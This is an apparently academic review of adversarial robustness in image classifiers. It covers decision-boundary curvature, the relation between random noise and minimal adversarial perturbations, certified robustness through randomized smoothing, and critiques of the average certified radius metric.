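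Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph of a cauliflower and the ImageNet network VGG-F. Random noise strong enough to change the label to "artichoke" was plainly visible. When the perturbation could combine ten random directions, it was much fainter, as expected from a factor of √10. In another example, the permitted directions were copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with d/m = 228, for which the formula gives a factor of about 15. The combination that fooled the network was invisible, although these directions were not random in the theorem's sense.

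### How much a boundary may bend

To extend the result to neural networks, Fawzi and colleagues needed to measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes. At each point on the boundary, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side. They do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. The curvature is 1/R, where R is the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary leaves room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero. If the boundary is a sphere, R is the sphere's radius.

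Curvature defined this way also depends on how close parts of the boundary are to each other. A flat strip of width w cannot contain a ball of radius greater than w/2, so its curvature is 2/w even though both edges are flat.

Even slight bending of the boundary matters because a random perturbation travels a long way sideways before reaching it. A perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace needs a length of about √(d/m)·Δ to reach the plane that touches the boundary at its nearest point, and nearly all of that length is parallel to the plane. After a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R has moved away from the plane by about s²/(2R). Since s² is about (d/m)·Δ², the shift is about (d/m)·Δ²/(2R), which is small compared with Δ only if R is much larger than (d/m)·Δ.

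The theorem turns this into a precise condition:

R ≥ 5·ζ₂·(d/m)·Δ

If the boundaries with all sufficiently close rival classes satisfy the condition, the distance within the subspace is between 0.875·√ζ₁ and 1.45·√ζ₂ times √(d/m)·Δ, with probability at least 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately. A condition on the combined boundary would usually fail, because that boundary can have a sharp corner where the boundaries of two rival classes meet, even for a linear classifier.

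The √d factor can fail when this condition isn't met. If x is at the centre of a spherical region, the boundary is equally far away in every direction, so random noise needs to be no longer than an adversarial perturbation, however large d is. If the boundary bends away from x, noise may miss it altogether. In the earlier example with the parabola x₂ = −x₁² and the input (1, 1.5), Δ is 1.733 and the condition requires a radius of at least 17, but the tightest ball, which touches the tip of the parabola, has a radius of 1/2. About 71% of straight lines through this input never meet the parabola, whereas almost every line would meet a flat boundary.

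The condition becomes much stricter as m falls. For 150,528 inputs, m = 0.01d and δ = 0.05, R has to be about 550 times Δ. With a single random direction (m = 1), d/m rises to 150,528 and ζ₂ to over 1,000, so R would have to be about 800 million times Δ. Nobody could confirm that a real network meets this condition, though much of the required ratio comes from the proof's conservative constants.

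### The test on four networks

Fawzi and colleagues therefore tested the prediction rather than the condition. For each of 1,000 random inputs per network, they drew a random subspace and searched for the smallest label-changing perturbation, first within the subspace and then without restriction. They divided the size of the first perturbation by the size of the second and by √(d/m), so a perfect prediction would give 1. The table shows the means and standard deviations of this ratio. Its last column gives the result expected for a single flat boundary at m/d = 1/100, calculated from the distribution of random projections.

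| Network | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/36 | m/d = 1/100 | Flat boundary, m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

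All the means are between 1.00 and 1.10, and at m/d = 1/100 they differ from the flat case by no more than 0.08. The large spread for MNIST is almost all due to chance, because 1% of 784 dimensions is only about eight. On ImageNet the spread is three or four times what chance would produce, so those boundaries are not perfectly flat or the searches were not perfectly accurate. The search method resembled DeepFool, which can overestimate distances considerably. Both distances in each ratio are upper bounds, so the ratio could be too high or too low.

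The table stops at m/d = 1/100, which for ImageNet still gives the attacker about 1,500 directions. It therefore doesn't test random noise, which corresponds to a single random direction and has the strictest curvature condition. For that case, Fawzi and colleagues drew the boundaries of three classifiers in the plane through an image that contains its smallest adversarial perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries were nearly straight except where those of two rival classes met. If the curvature of one of these curves is used as an estimate of 1/R, the condition would hold for m as low as 0.001d, which is still about 150 directions on ImageNet. They didn't estimate R itself because that is difficult in high dimensions. A curve in one such plane can miss the directions in which the boundary bends most.

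### Other kinds of noise

Franceschi and colleagues tested random noise directly and extended the result to other distributions. In their first family, the noise is uniform in an ℓp ball, and they compare its radius with the minimal perturbation in the same norm. For a linear classifier with weights w, the ratio is, up to constants that depend on ε,

d^(1/p)·‖w‖_q/‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

In the ℓ₂ norm (p = 2), random noise must be about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation. In other norms, the ratio depends on how the classifier's weights are distributed across coordinates. For example, ℓ∞ noise changes each coordinate by a random amount between −η and η. These changes partly cancel in the score, and their combined effect is typically η·‖w‖₂/√3. An attack with the same limit can push every coordinate in the harmful direction and change the score by η·‖w‖₁. The ratio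 therefore grows with ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is √d if all the weights are equal in size.

In ℓ∞, however, a high-dimensional input doesn't guarantee that random noise must be much larger than the minimal adversarial perturbation to change the label. If only one weight is nonzero, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 and the classifier depends on a single pixel. ℓ∞ noise only 3% larger than the minimal perturbation then changes the label in 1.5% of draws.

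For typical weights, random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation. If w points in a random direction, the factor between them approaches 0.80√d in ℓ∞ and √(2 ln d)·√d in ℓ1. With 3,072 coordinates, the factor is about 44 in ℓ∞, 55 in ℓ2 and 222 in ℓ1.

The second family is Gaussian noise that can vary in strength between pixels and be correlated across them. Its covariance matrix Σ is scaled so that the average squared length of the noise is 1. The noise moves x towards or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of ‖√Σ·w‖₂/‖w‖₂, so the ratio of the required noise size to Δ is of the order of the inverse, ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ·w‖₂. Independent noise of equal strength in every pixel gives √d again. If the noise shifts all pixels up or down together, the ratio for the brightness classifier is of order 1, because all of the noise points along its weights. The same noise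 would have no effect on a classifier whose weights add up to zero.

For neural networks, Franceschi and colleagues replace the condition on curvature with a weaker one. It uses the plane that touches the boundary at the boundary point nearest to x. Near x, the boundary must stay between two planes parallel to this one, at distances (1 − γ)Δ and (1 + γ)Δ from x. The bounds for linear classifiers then hold with extra factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ, and with w replaced by the gradient at the nearest boundary point. The boundary can have corners, as it does in ReLU networks, and the noise only has to meet the condition with high probability. But the condition has to hold as far from x as the noise reaches, which is typically of the order of √d times Δ.

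One experiment tested the prediction in several norms, counting the noise as too strong once it changed the label in a fraction ε = 1.5% of draws. A single constant, 0.72, was fitted on a linear classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The same constant then accurately predicted the noise radius of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs for every norm tried. This is better evidence for ordinary random noise than the subspace experiment, but it covers only part of the range. At ε = 1.5%, the draws that change the label point towards the boundary more than usual, and in ℓ2 they reach a flat boundary after about 0.46√d·Δ, while a typical random line has to go three times as far.

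The same formula predicts how coarsely one can round an image's pixel values. Rounding to steps of size s changes each pixel by up to s/2, much like ℓ∞ noise. For an ImageNet photograph with d = 150,528, the permitted step is about 315 times the ℓ∞ minimal perturbation. If that perturbation is 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 255, steps of about 32 should leave the classification unchanged. This gives eight levels, or 3 bits. On 8,000 photographs, the predicted number of bits was close to the measured number.

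The √d prediction was less accurate for noise that depends on the image. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, keeping the total amount the same for every image, and allowed 15% of draws to change the label. If the boundary's direction were unrelated to the white pixels' positions, the ratio would lie between ½√d and 2√d. The ratio was roughly within this range for most of 30,000 photographs, but it could exceed the upper limit for images with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background and are therefore related to the boundary's direction. This would be consistent with the network giving the background little weight and so tolerating more noise there than predicted.

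### Curvature in adversarial and random directions

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature directly. Cutting the boundary along one direction produces a curve, and the curvature in that direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve. With 3,072 inputs, each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures, in directions at right angles to each other. A principal curvature is positive where the boundary wraps around the image and negative where it bends away. Computing the principal curvatures requires second derivatives, so the researchers trained two ResNet-50 networks with smooth activation functions on CIFAR-10, one ordinarily and one with adversarial training. They used 50 test images and ten adversarial directions for each.

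The boundary bent notably more within the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces. This supports the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat in the directions relevant to random noise. Every boundary point also had both positive and negative curvatures. In a random direction, the boundary's distance from its tangent plane depends mainly on the average of the principal curvatures, in which opposite signs cancel. The size of the ball in the 2016 theorem depends instead on the most extreme curvature. This difference helps explain why the √d rule can work for networks that are far from meeting the theorem's condition.

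In the ordinary network, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative. Random noise must be slightly larger to cross a boundary that bends away from the image than to cross a flat one. Three of the four networks in the 2016 test deviated from the flat case in that direction, although none of them was the ordinary network described here.

The distances show more clearly that the boundary isn't a plane. In Paiton and colleagues' search, each new direction had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. For a linear classifier with ten classes, this search would run out after nine directions, because each class has nine boundaries around it and moving at right angles to all nine directions never changes the label. On the networks, the search found 50 directions for every image before the researchers stopped it. For the ordinary network, the boundary was within 0.25 of the image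 in the nearest direction for 98% of images, and in the tenth direction for 89%.

The √d rule can still hold when many pieces of boundary lie near an image, but its constant changes. If an image had 50 flat boundaries at the same distance Δ, all at right angles to each other, a random line could meet any of them, and the median distance along it to the nearest one would be about 0.4√d·Δ, compared with 1.5√d·Δ for a single boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured distances only in adversarial subspaces, so their results don't show what the constant is for these networks.

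Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, though less so in random subspaces than in adversarial ones. This doesn't necessarily bring a network closer to the theorem's condition, which depends on Δ/R, the distance to the boundary divided by its radius of curvature. The median distance in the nearest direction also rose, from just over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1, so the curvature would have to fall by the same factor to keep Δ/R unchanged.

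Some older curvature figures may be unreliable. Paiton and colleagues tested two published formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. The formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli was often wrong by orders of magnitude. The formula by Poole and colleagues seems usable, because its errors were exactly those that one extra zero among otherwise correct values would cause. The 2016 theorem does not rely on either formula.

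### Dimension and distance

The number of directions that lead to another class is also the subject of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They examined the set of all images to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they started from random pixels and followed the gradient until the confidence was high enough. They then computed the participation ratio of the samples,

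(Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes. It equals the number of coordinates if the samples spread equally in every direction, and 1 if they all lie along a line.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction is close to any image. In their simplified model, the confident region is a k-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position among images with D pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

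(D − k)/6 + (the shortfall of the ellipsoid's radius)²

The reasoning resembles that for random subspaces. The squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6. If the ellipsoid is large enough, differences along its k dimensions add nothing to the squared distance, so only the other D − k dimensions contribute. For CIFAR-10 and ellipsoids of the chosen size, the squared distance falls from about 500 when k is small to about 50 when k = D.

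Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance from random images to the confident region rose from near zero to about 600 as the participation ratio fell. ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

These distances are not values of Δ(x), because they run from random pixels to a region of high confidence in one chosen class, and each is the length of the path's net displacement, with no search for the nearest point. The largest exceed 512, the average squared distance between two random images, so some may be far from minimal. In a check on one class, starting from real photographs gave slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly across networks with the distances from random pixels.

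The proposed cause is also less certain than the correlation. Because a network's confidence changes continuously, the region where it exceeds 90% has, strictly speaking, all 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is robust or fragile. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, while the term (D − k)/6 assumes that dimensions are actually missing. A linear classifier shows that the number of dimensions alone can't determine the distance. Each of its two classes fills one side of a plane, which is a region of full dimension, and the plane can be any distance from x.

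## Predicting the adversarial distance from errors in Gaussian noise

If the decision boundary near an input is flat, the share of noisy copies that land beyond it depends only on the distance to the boundary and the strength of the noise. One can therefore predict this distance from a classifier's error rate in noise, without running an attack. Ford and colleagues did this for several image networks to test whether adversarial examples are closer than predicted.

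### The formula for a flat boundary

Suppose a correctly classified input x lies at distance Δ from a flat boundary, and the classifier is wrong about every point beyond it. As before, only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. For Gaussian noise, this component is normal with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates there are. The error rate is the probability that it exceeds Δ:

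μ = Φ(−Δ/σ)

Here μ is the error rate in noise, not the data distribution as before, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is less than t. Solving for the distance gives

Δ = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The result is positive because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below 50%.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is σ√d = 5.54 away, 24 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the boundary. The distance to the nearest error depends only on σ and the error rate, so the dimension d affects only the length of the noise, which grows as √d, as derived earlier.

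The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

Ford and colleagues found that changes to ImageNet photographs smaller than 5 in ℓ2 were almost imperceptible. They calculated that a network with flat boundaries could resist every such change only if its error rate were below 10⁻¹⁵ even in heavy noise with σ = 0.6.

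### How well the formula fits neural networks

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each data set, one network was trained normally and one was trained on noisy images. The third CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with a PGD attack. They plotted the medians for groups of 50 images, and most points lay close to the line the formula predicts, Δ = 2.33σ.

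The attack searched only within a distance of 1, which the formula predicts at σ = 0.43, so the plot can't confirm the formula for images that tolerate more noise than that. The plot also shows medians of 50 images, not how much individual images scatter around the line. And because an attack can miss closer errors, some of the true distances may be below the line.

The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, with errors farther away than predicted. Several boundaries around the same image would have this effect. With the 50 boundaries at right angles from the earlier example, a total error rate of 1% means that noise crosses each boundary in only about 0.02% of draws, so each is 3.54σ away. The formula would give 2.33σ, which is about a third too small. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increased the number of different classes near an image,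 which may explain part of the deviation, although they studied different networks.

The formula can also give a distance that is far too large, as it does for one ImageNet photograph of a panda. The network labelled 0.1% of copies with added noise of σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle", and from this rate the formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. In a two-dimensional slice through the photograph, this error and one found with random noise lay in the same region, whose edge looked nearly straight. But an attack allowed to target any class found an error at only 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

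If the boundary with "indri" were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. If the network gave that label less often than that, the boundary must bend away from the photograph or enclose only a small region. Random noise rarely reaches such a region, so we can learn little about it from errors in noise, but an attack can reach it directly.

Another of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image, fits the formula better. The network misclassified about 1.7% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.05, which predicts a distance of 0.106, and the attack found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged a large number of the misclassified copies. A typical noisy copy is about 2.8 from the original, but the average was only 0.33 away and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that point in unrelated directions and keeps what the errors have in common, so many of the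 errors must lie in roughly the same direction from the image, as they would beyond a flat boundary.

Errors in noise can also expose a failed attack, because counting them requires no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels and randomly resizing the image. Other researchers had already shown that these defences mask gradients rather than improve robustness, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a defence greatly increases the distances an attack finds but leaves the errors in noise unchanged, gradient masking is a likely explanation, but a network with strongly curved boundaries, such as Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, can also resist small perturbations without doing better in noise.

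### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

The formula can fail badly when the boundary is curved. Suppose inputs have 3,072 coordinates, and a classifier is right everywhere inside a ball of radius 5.71 around x and wrong everywhere outside it. The length of noise with σ = 0.1 varies slightly around 5.54, so about 1% of noisy copies land outside the ball. The formula predicts an error at distance 0.23, but the nearest error is 5.71 away.

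A similar statement about the noisy copies, however, is true for every classifier. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the theorem behind the earlier limit on ρ_adv for generated images. If the error rate μ in noise is below 50%, then

median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Equality holds if the errors fill one side of a plane. In the ball example, a typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from the edge, which is within the limit of 0.23.

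The inequality comes from a more general one. For any distance t, the share of noisy copies that lie within t of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ)

Setting t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the expression in brackets zero, and Φ(0) is one half, which gives the median. If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

Ford and colleagues compared this limit with distances measured on the same five networks. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran a 200-step PGD attack from every copy and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, the medians were already close to the limit. Noisy images can therefore be much farther from errors only if the network makes fewer errors in noise.

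The inequality bounds the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy of an image, whereas ρ_adv averages the distance from the clean image. In high dimensions, noisy copies are almost never close to the original, so the bound need not hold for the clean image. Clean images also fit the formula fairly well, but this is an experimental finding about these networks.

### Randomized smoothing

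The same expression gives a guarantee for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and use it to define a smoothed classifier g. The label g(x) is the one that f gives most often to noisy copies of x, so g classifies by majority vote. If the winning label has a vote share p_A above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

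R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

changes the label that g gives. For σ = 0.25 and a 99% majority, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

If the majority label is correct, p_A is 1 − μ, so R is the distance that the flat-boundary formula gives. The proof shows why. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ, and some noisy copies that used to get the winning label may now get another. Among all classifiers with vote share p_A at x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its vote share at x + δ is

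Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < R. In the example, a perturbation of 0.3 leaves at least 87% of the votes, and one of 0.58 leaves at least 50%. Since f might be this worst-case classifier, the vote share alone can't guarantee a larger radius. Earlier proofs by other researchers gave smaller radii for the same method.

With more than two classes, the radius can be larger if the remaining votes are spread out. If the runner-up has a share p_B, the radius is

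R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.25, 60% of the votes for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, this gives 0.19. Assuming that all the other votes go to one class gives only 0.06, but this simpler version is more common because it requires estimating only one share.

### The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier

The certified radius R does not bound the distance from x to the decision boundary of f. Suppose f labels x correctly but is wrong everywhere in a ball of radius 0.01 whose centre is 0.02 from x. In thousands of dimensions, noise with σ = 0.25 practically never lands in that ball, so the vote share and the radius of 0.58 stay the same. The minimal perturbation Δ(x) is 0.01 for f and at least 0.58 for g, so certifying g does not protect someone who deploys f. For the same reason, R can serve as a lower bound for checking the distances an attack finds only if the attack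 targets g rather than f.

A two-class linear classifier is an exception, because smoothing does not change any of its labels. In the first distance example, the input (3, 4) was 4 away from a flat boundary. With σ = 2, the vote share is Φ(2) = 97.7%, so R is 2 × 2 = 4, which is the exact distance.

Nobody can compute the vote share of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

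1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x with f and take the most common label as the likely winner.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on its vote share that is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it as p_A in the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

The number of samples limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 99.993%, so R is about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.95.

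Certifying an ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on one graphics card, so 50,000 photographs would take about 1,500 hours. *RRISE* (2026) reduces the work by training a second network to predict the vote shares directly. A one-time calibration then turns the predictions into radii that hold with high probability.

Using g also takes more computation than using f, since every prediction needs many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force it to abstain with a perturbation slightly smaller than R, because the true majority may then be barely above one half.

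An ordinary network does badly on heavily noisy images because it was not trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. The table gives their ImageNet results for 500 test images, with the best σ for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the value in the row.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without perturbation | Best σ |
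|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

Stronger noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. The right σ also depends on resolution, because larger images can take more noise per pixel before their content disappears. In the earlier example, where an image is enlarged to twice its width and height, noise with 2σ has the same effect on the large image as noise with σ had on the small one, so the certified radius doubles along with the raw ℓ2 distance.

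The certified radius R is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary of g. To show how much larger the true distance may be, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports an attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. The attack changed the label within 1.5R for 17% of the correctly classified and certified images, and within 2R for 53%. The true distance is therefore at most 2R for about half of these images. For the rest, it is uncertain because the attack may have missed closer perturbations.

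### The average certified radius

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, define robustness as the mean minimal perturbation, with zero for misclassified inputs. Because they can't compute this for a smoothed classifier, they report the average certified radius (ACR), which Zhai and colleagues had used before them:

ACR = (1/n) Σᵢ R(xᵢ)·1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

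The last factor is 1 if g gives the true label yᵢ and 0 if it gives another label or abstains. Apart from sampling error, ACR is therefore a lower bound on the robustness of g as Jeong and Shin define it.

ACR depends on the strength of the noise as well as on the network. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images, it is 0.486 with σ = 0.25, 0.562 with σ = 0.5 and 0.534 with σ = 1. With the usual 100,000 samples, even a perfect classifier can't exceed 0.95 with σ = 0.25 or 3.8 with σ = 1. Comparisons of training methods therefore normally use the same σ. The reported gains can be small. For example, Jeong and Shin's method raised the ACR of an already strong CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.785 to 0.799.

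### The case against averaging certified radii

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using ACR. They first prove that a constant classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. It gives all noisy copies of an image the same label, so the image's certified radius grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The classifier is correct on images of the class it always predicts, and the radii of those images are enough to raise the average.

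They also show that changing the number of samples can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In a task with two equally common classes and σ = 1, they compare a constant classifier with one that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
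| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. The other classifier's ACR approaches 1.28, while the constant one reaches 1.9 with 100,000 copies and keeps growing.

A constant classifier also has an infinite ρ_adv, so the first objection applies to any average of distances that doesn't also check accuracy. This objection matters less in practice when there are many classes. For ten equally common classes and σ = 1, a constant classifier's ACR is about 0.38 with 100,000 copies, well below the 0.534 of the network trained on noisy images. Matching 0.534 would take about 150 million copies per image. The dependence on the number of samples is specific to certified radii, since an exact distance doesn't change with the effort put into measuring it.

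The main complaint about ACR is that it rewards improvements on images that are already easy. Raising an image's share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.76σ to its radius, slightly more than raising another image's share from 0% to 76%. An image with fewer than half of its votes correct contributes nothing, so raising its share from 10% to 40% doesn't change ACR.

To show that this affects real comparisons, Sun and colleagues designed a training method to neglect hard images. It drops training images with a low vote share, gives more weight to those with large radii, and searches for noise that still causes errors on easy images. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it dropped 20% of the training images. The table compares it with simple training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR. The last four columns give the certified accuracy at each radius.

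| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method with the highest ACR has the lowest accuracy at radius 0. Its lead over CAT-RS is too small to matter, because three runs averaged 0.759 with a standard deviation of 0.001. With σ = 0.25, the average of three runs was slightly below CAT-RS, and the lead was clear only with σ = 1 (0.843 against 0.815). But the argument doesn't depend on beating CAT-RS, because if the aim is to protect every kind of image, a method that ignores a fifth of its training images should not look about as robust as the best alternative.

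The table also supports a more favourable reading of ACR. Compared with training on noisy images only, both of the other methods lose accuracy at radius 0 but gain much more at 1.0 and 1.5. Their average distance is larger, as ACR indicates, though readers would be wrong to take a higher ACR to mean that a classifier is better at every radius. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress, since the newer methods raise certified accuracy at large radii.

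They also surveyed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customised the network and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based the claim on ACR alone, without improving results at every radius.

They recommend two kinds of results in place of ACR. If the number of samples is fixed, researchers can report the highest certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the best σ for each. Otherwise, they can publish the distribution of vote shares over the test images, estimated from many samples. Readers can then calculate the certified accuracy for any number of samples without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 samples and 99% confidence requires a vote share of at least 81%. Their CIFAR-10 model reaches this on 31.6% of images.

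By this standard, one model is better than another only if it has at least as many images above every vote share from 50% to 100%, and often neither model does. For example, with σ = 0.5, the model that neglects hard images has the highest ACR but is the worst for vote shares below 75%.

Researchers have continued to use ACR since then. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies how much ACR falls when there are fewer samples, and writes it as an integral over the distribution of vote shares:

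ACR = ∫ R(p)·Pr(p) dp, for p from 0.5 to 1

Here Pr(p) is the density of vote shares in the data set, and R(p) is the radius that the chosen number of samples can certify. If Pr(p) covers only correctly labelled images, the integral gives the ACR defined above. So if a paper publishes the distribution, readers can also calculate ACR for any number of samples.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), three of the critics, have since reported their own results one radius at a time in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Their method chooses σ separately for each image, because no single value gives high certified accuracy at both small and large radii. A second smoothed classifier selects σ, so the certified radius is the smaller of two radii, the one within which the choice of σ provably stays the same and the one within which the label does. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier methods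 that vary σ, by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

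## Whether training against noise or attacks improves both

For a single input near a flat boundary, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error. This doesn't show whether networks that tolerate more noise also tend to have larger distances, or whether training a network to improve one quantity improves the other. If all boundaries stayed flat during training, noise tolerance and distance would have to grow by the same factor. But training can bend boundaries or create new ones, and networks can also differ in both quantities for unrelated reasons, such as accuracy. The best evidence about cause and effect comes from training the same kind of network on the same data in different ways.

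### Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training

Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training images, while adversarial training uses images that an attack has perturbed. Ford and colleagues compared both with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Both methods raised the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and both raised the distance to the nearest error that the PGD attack found. Gaussian augmentation raised the noise level more than adversarial training did, but raised the distance less.

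Gaussian augmentation has a limited effect on the distance to the nearest error because the networks still make errors in the noise they were trained on. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. After training with σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least 0.1% in that noise. By the flat-boundary formula, each of these images has an error within a distance of 0.31, which is less than the customary ℓ2 attack size of 0.5.

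An ImageNet network trained on noise reached 65% accuracy on images with noise of σ = 0.4, and its accuracy on clean images fell only from 75.9% to 74.2%. The gradient-masking defences mentioned earlier did not improve robustness to noise.

Adversarial training can also reduce noise tolerance. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network from Madry and colleagues, which resists small ℓ∞ changes mainly by turning pixels black or white at a threshold. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, its accuracy was 28%, compared with 81% for the ordinary network.

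Kindermans and Staats found a case where Gaussian augmentation alone was almost enough to make a network resist attacks. Adding noise of σ = 0.08 to their 66 million training drawings of curves raised accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.15 from 12.9% to 92.8%. The flat-boundary formula helps explain why. By this formula, an image resists an attack of 0.15 if its error rate is below 3% at σ = 0.08, while resisting the customary CIFAR-10 attack of 0.5 would require an error rate below one in three million at σ = 0.1.

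Kindermans and Staats don't expect the method to work as well on ordinary photographs, because there are far fewer of them and their labels are less clear. Larger images were also harder to protect. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the drawings and doubled the attack size to match, accuracy under attack was 88.5%.

### Why fog and contrast get worse

Other changes to images also matter in practice. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. But at the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 86% to 55%, and Gaussian augmentation lowered it to 19%.

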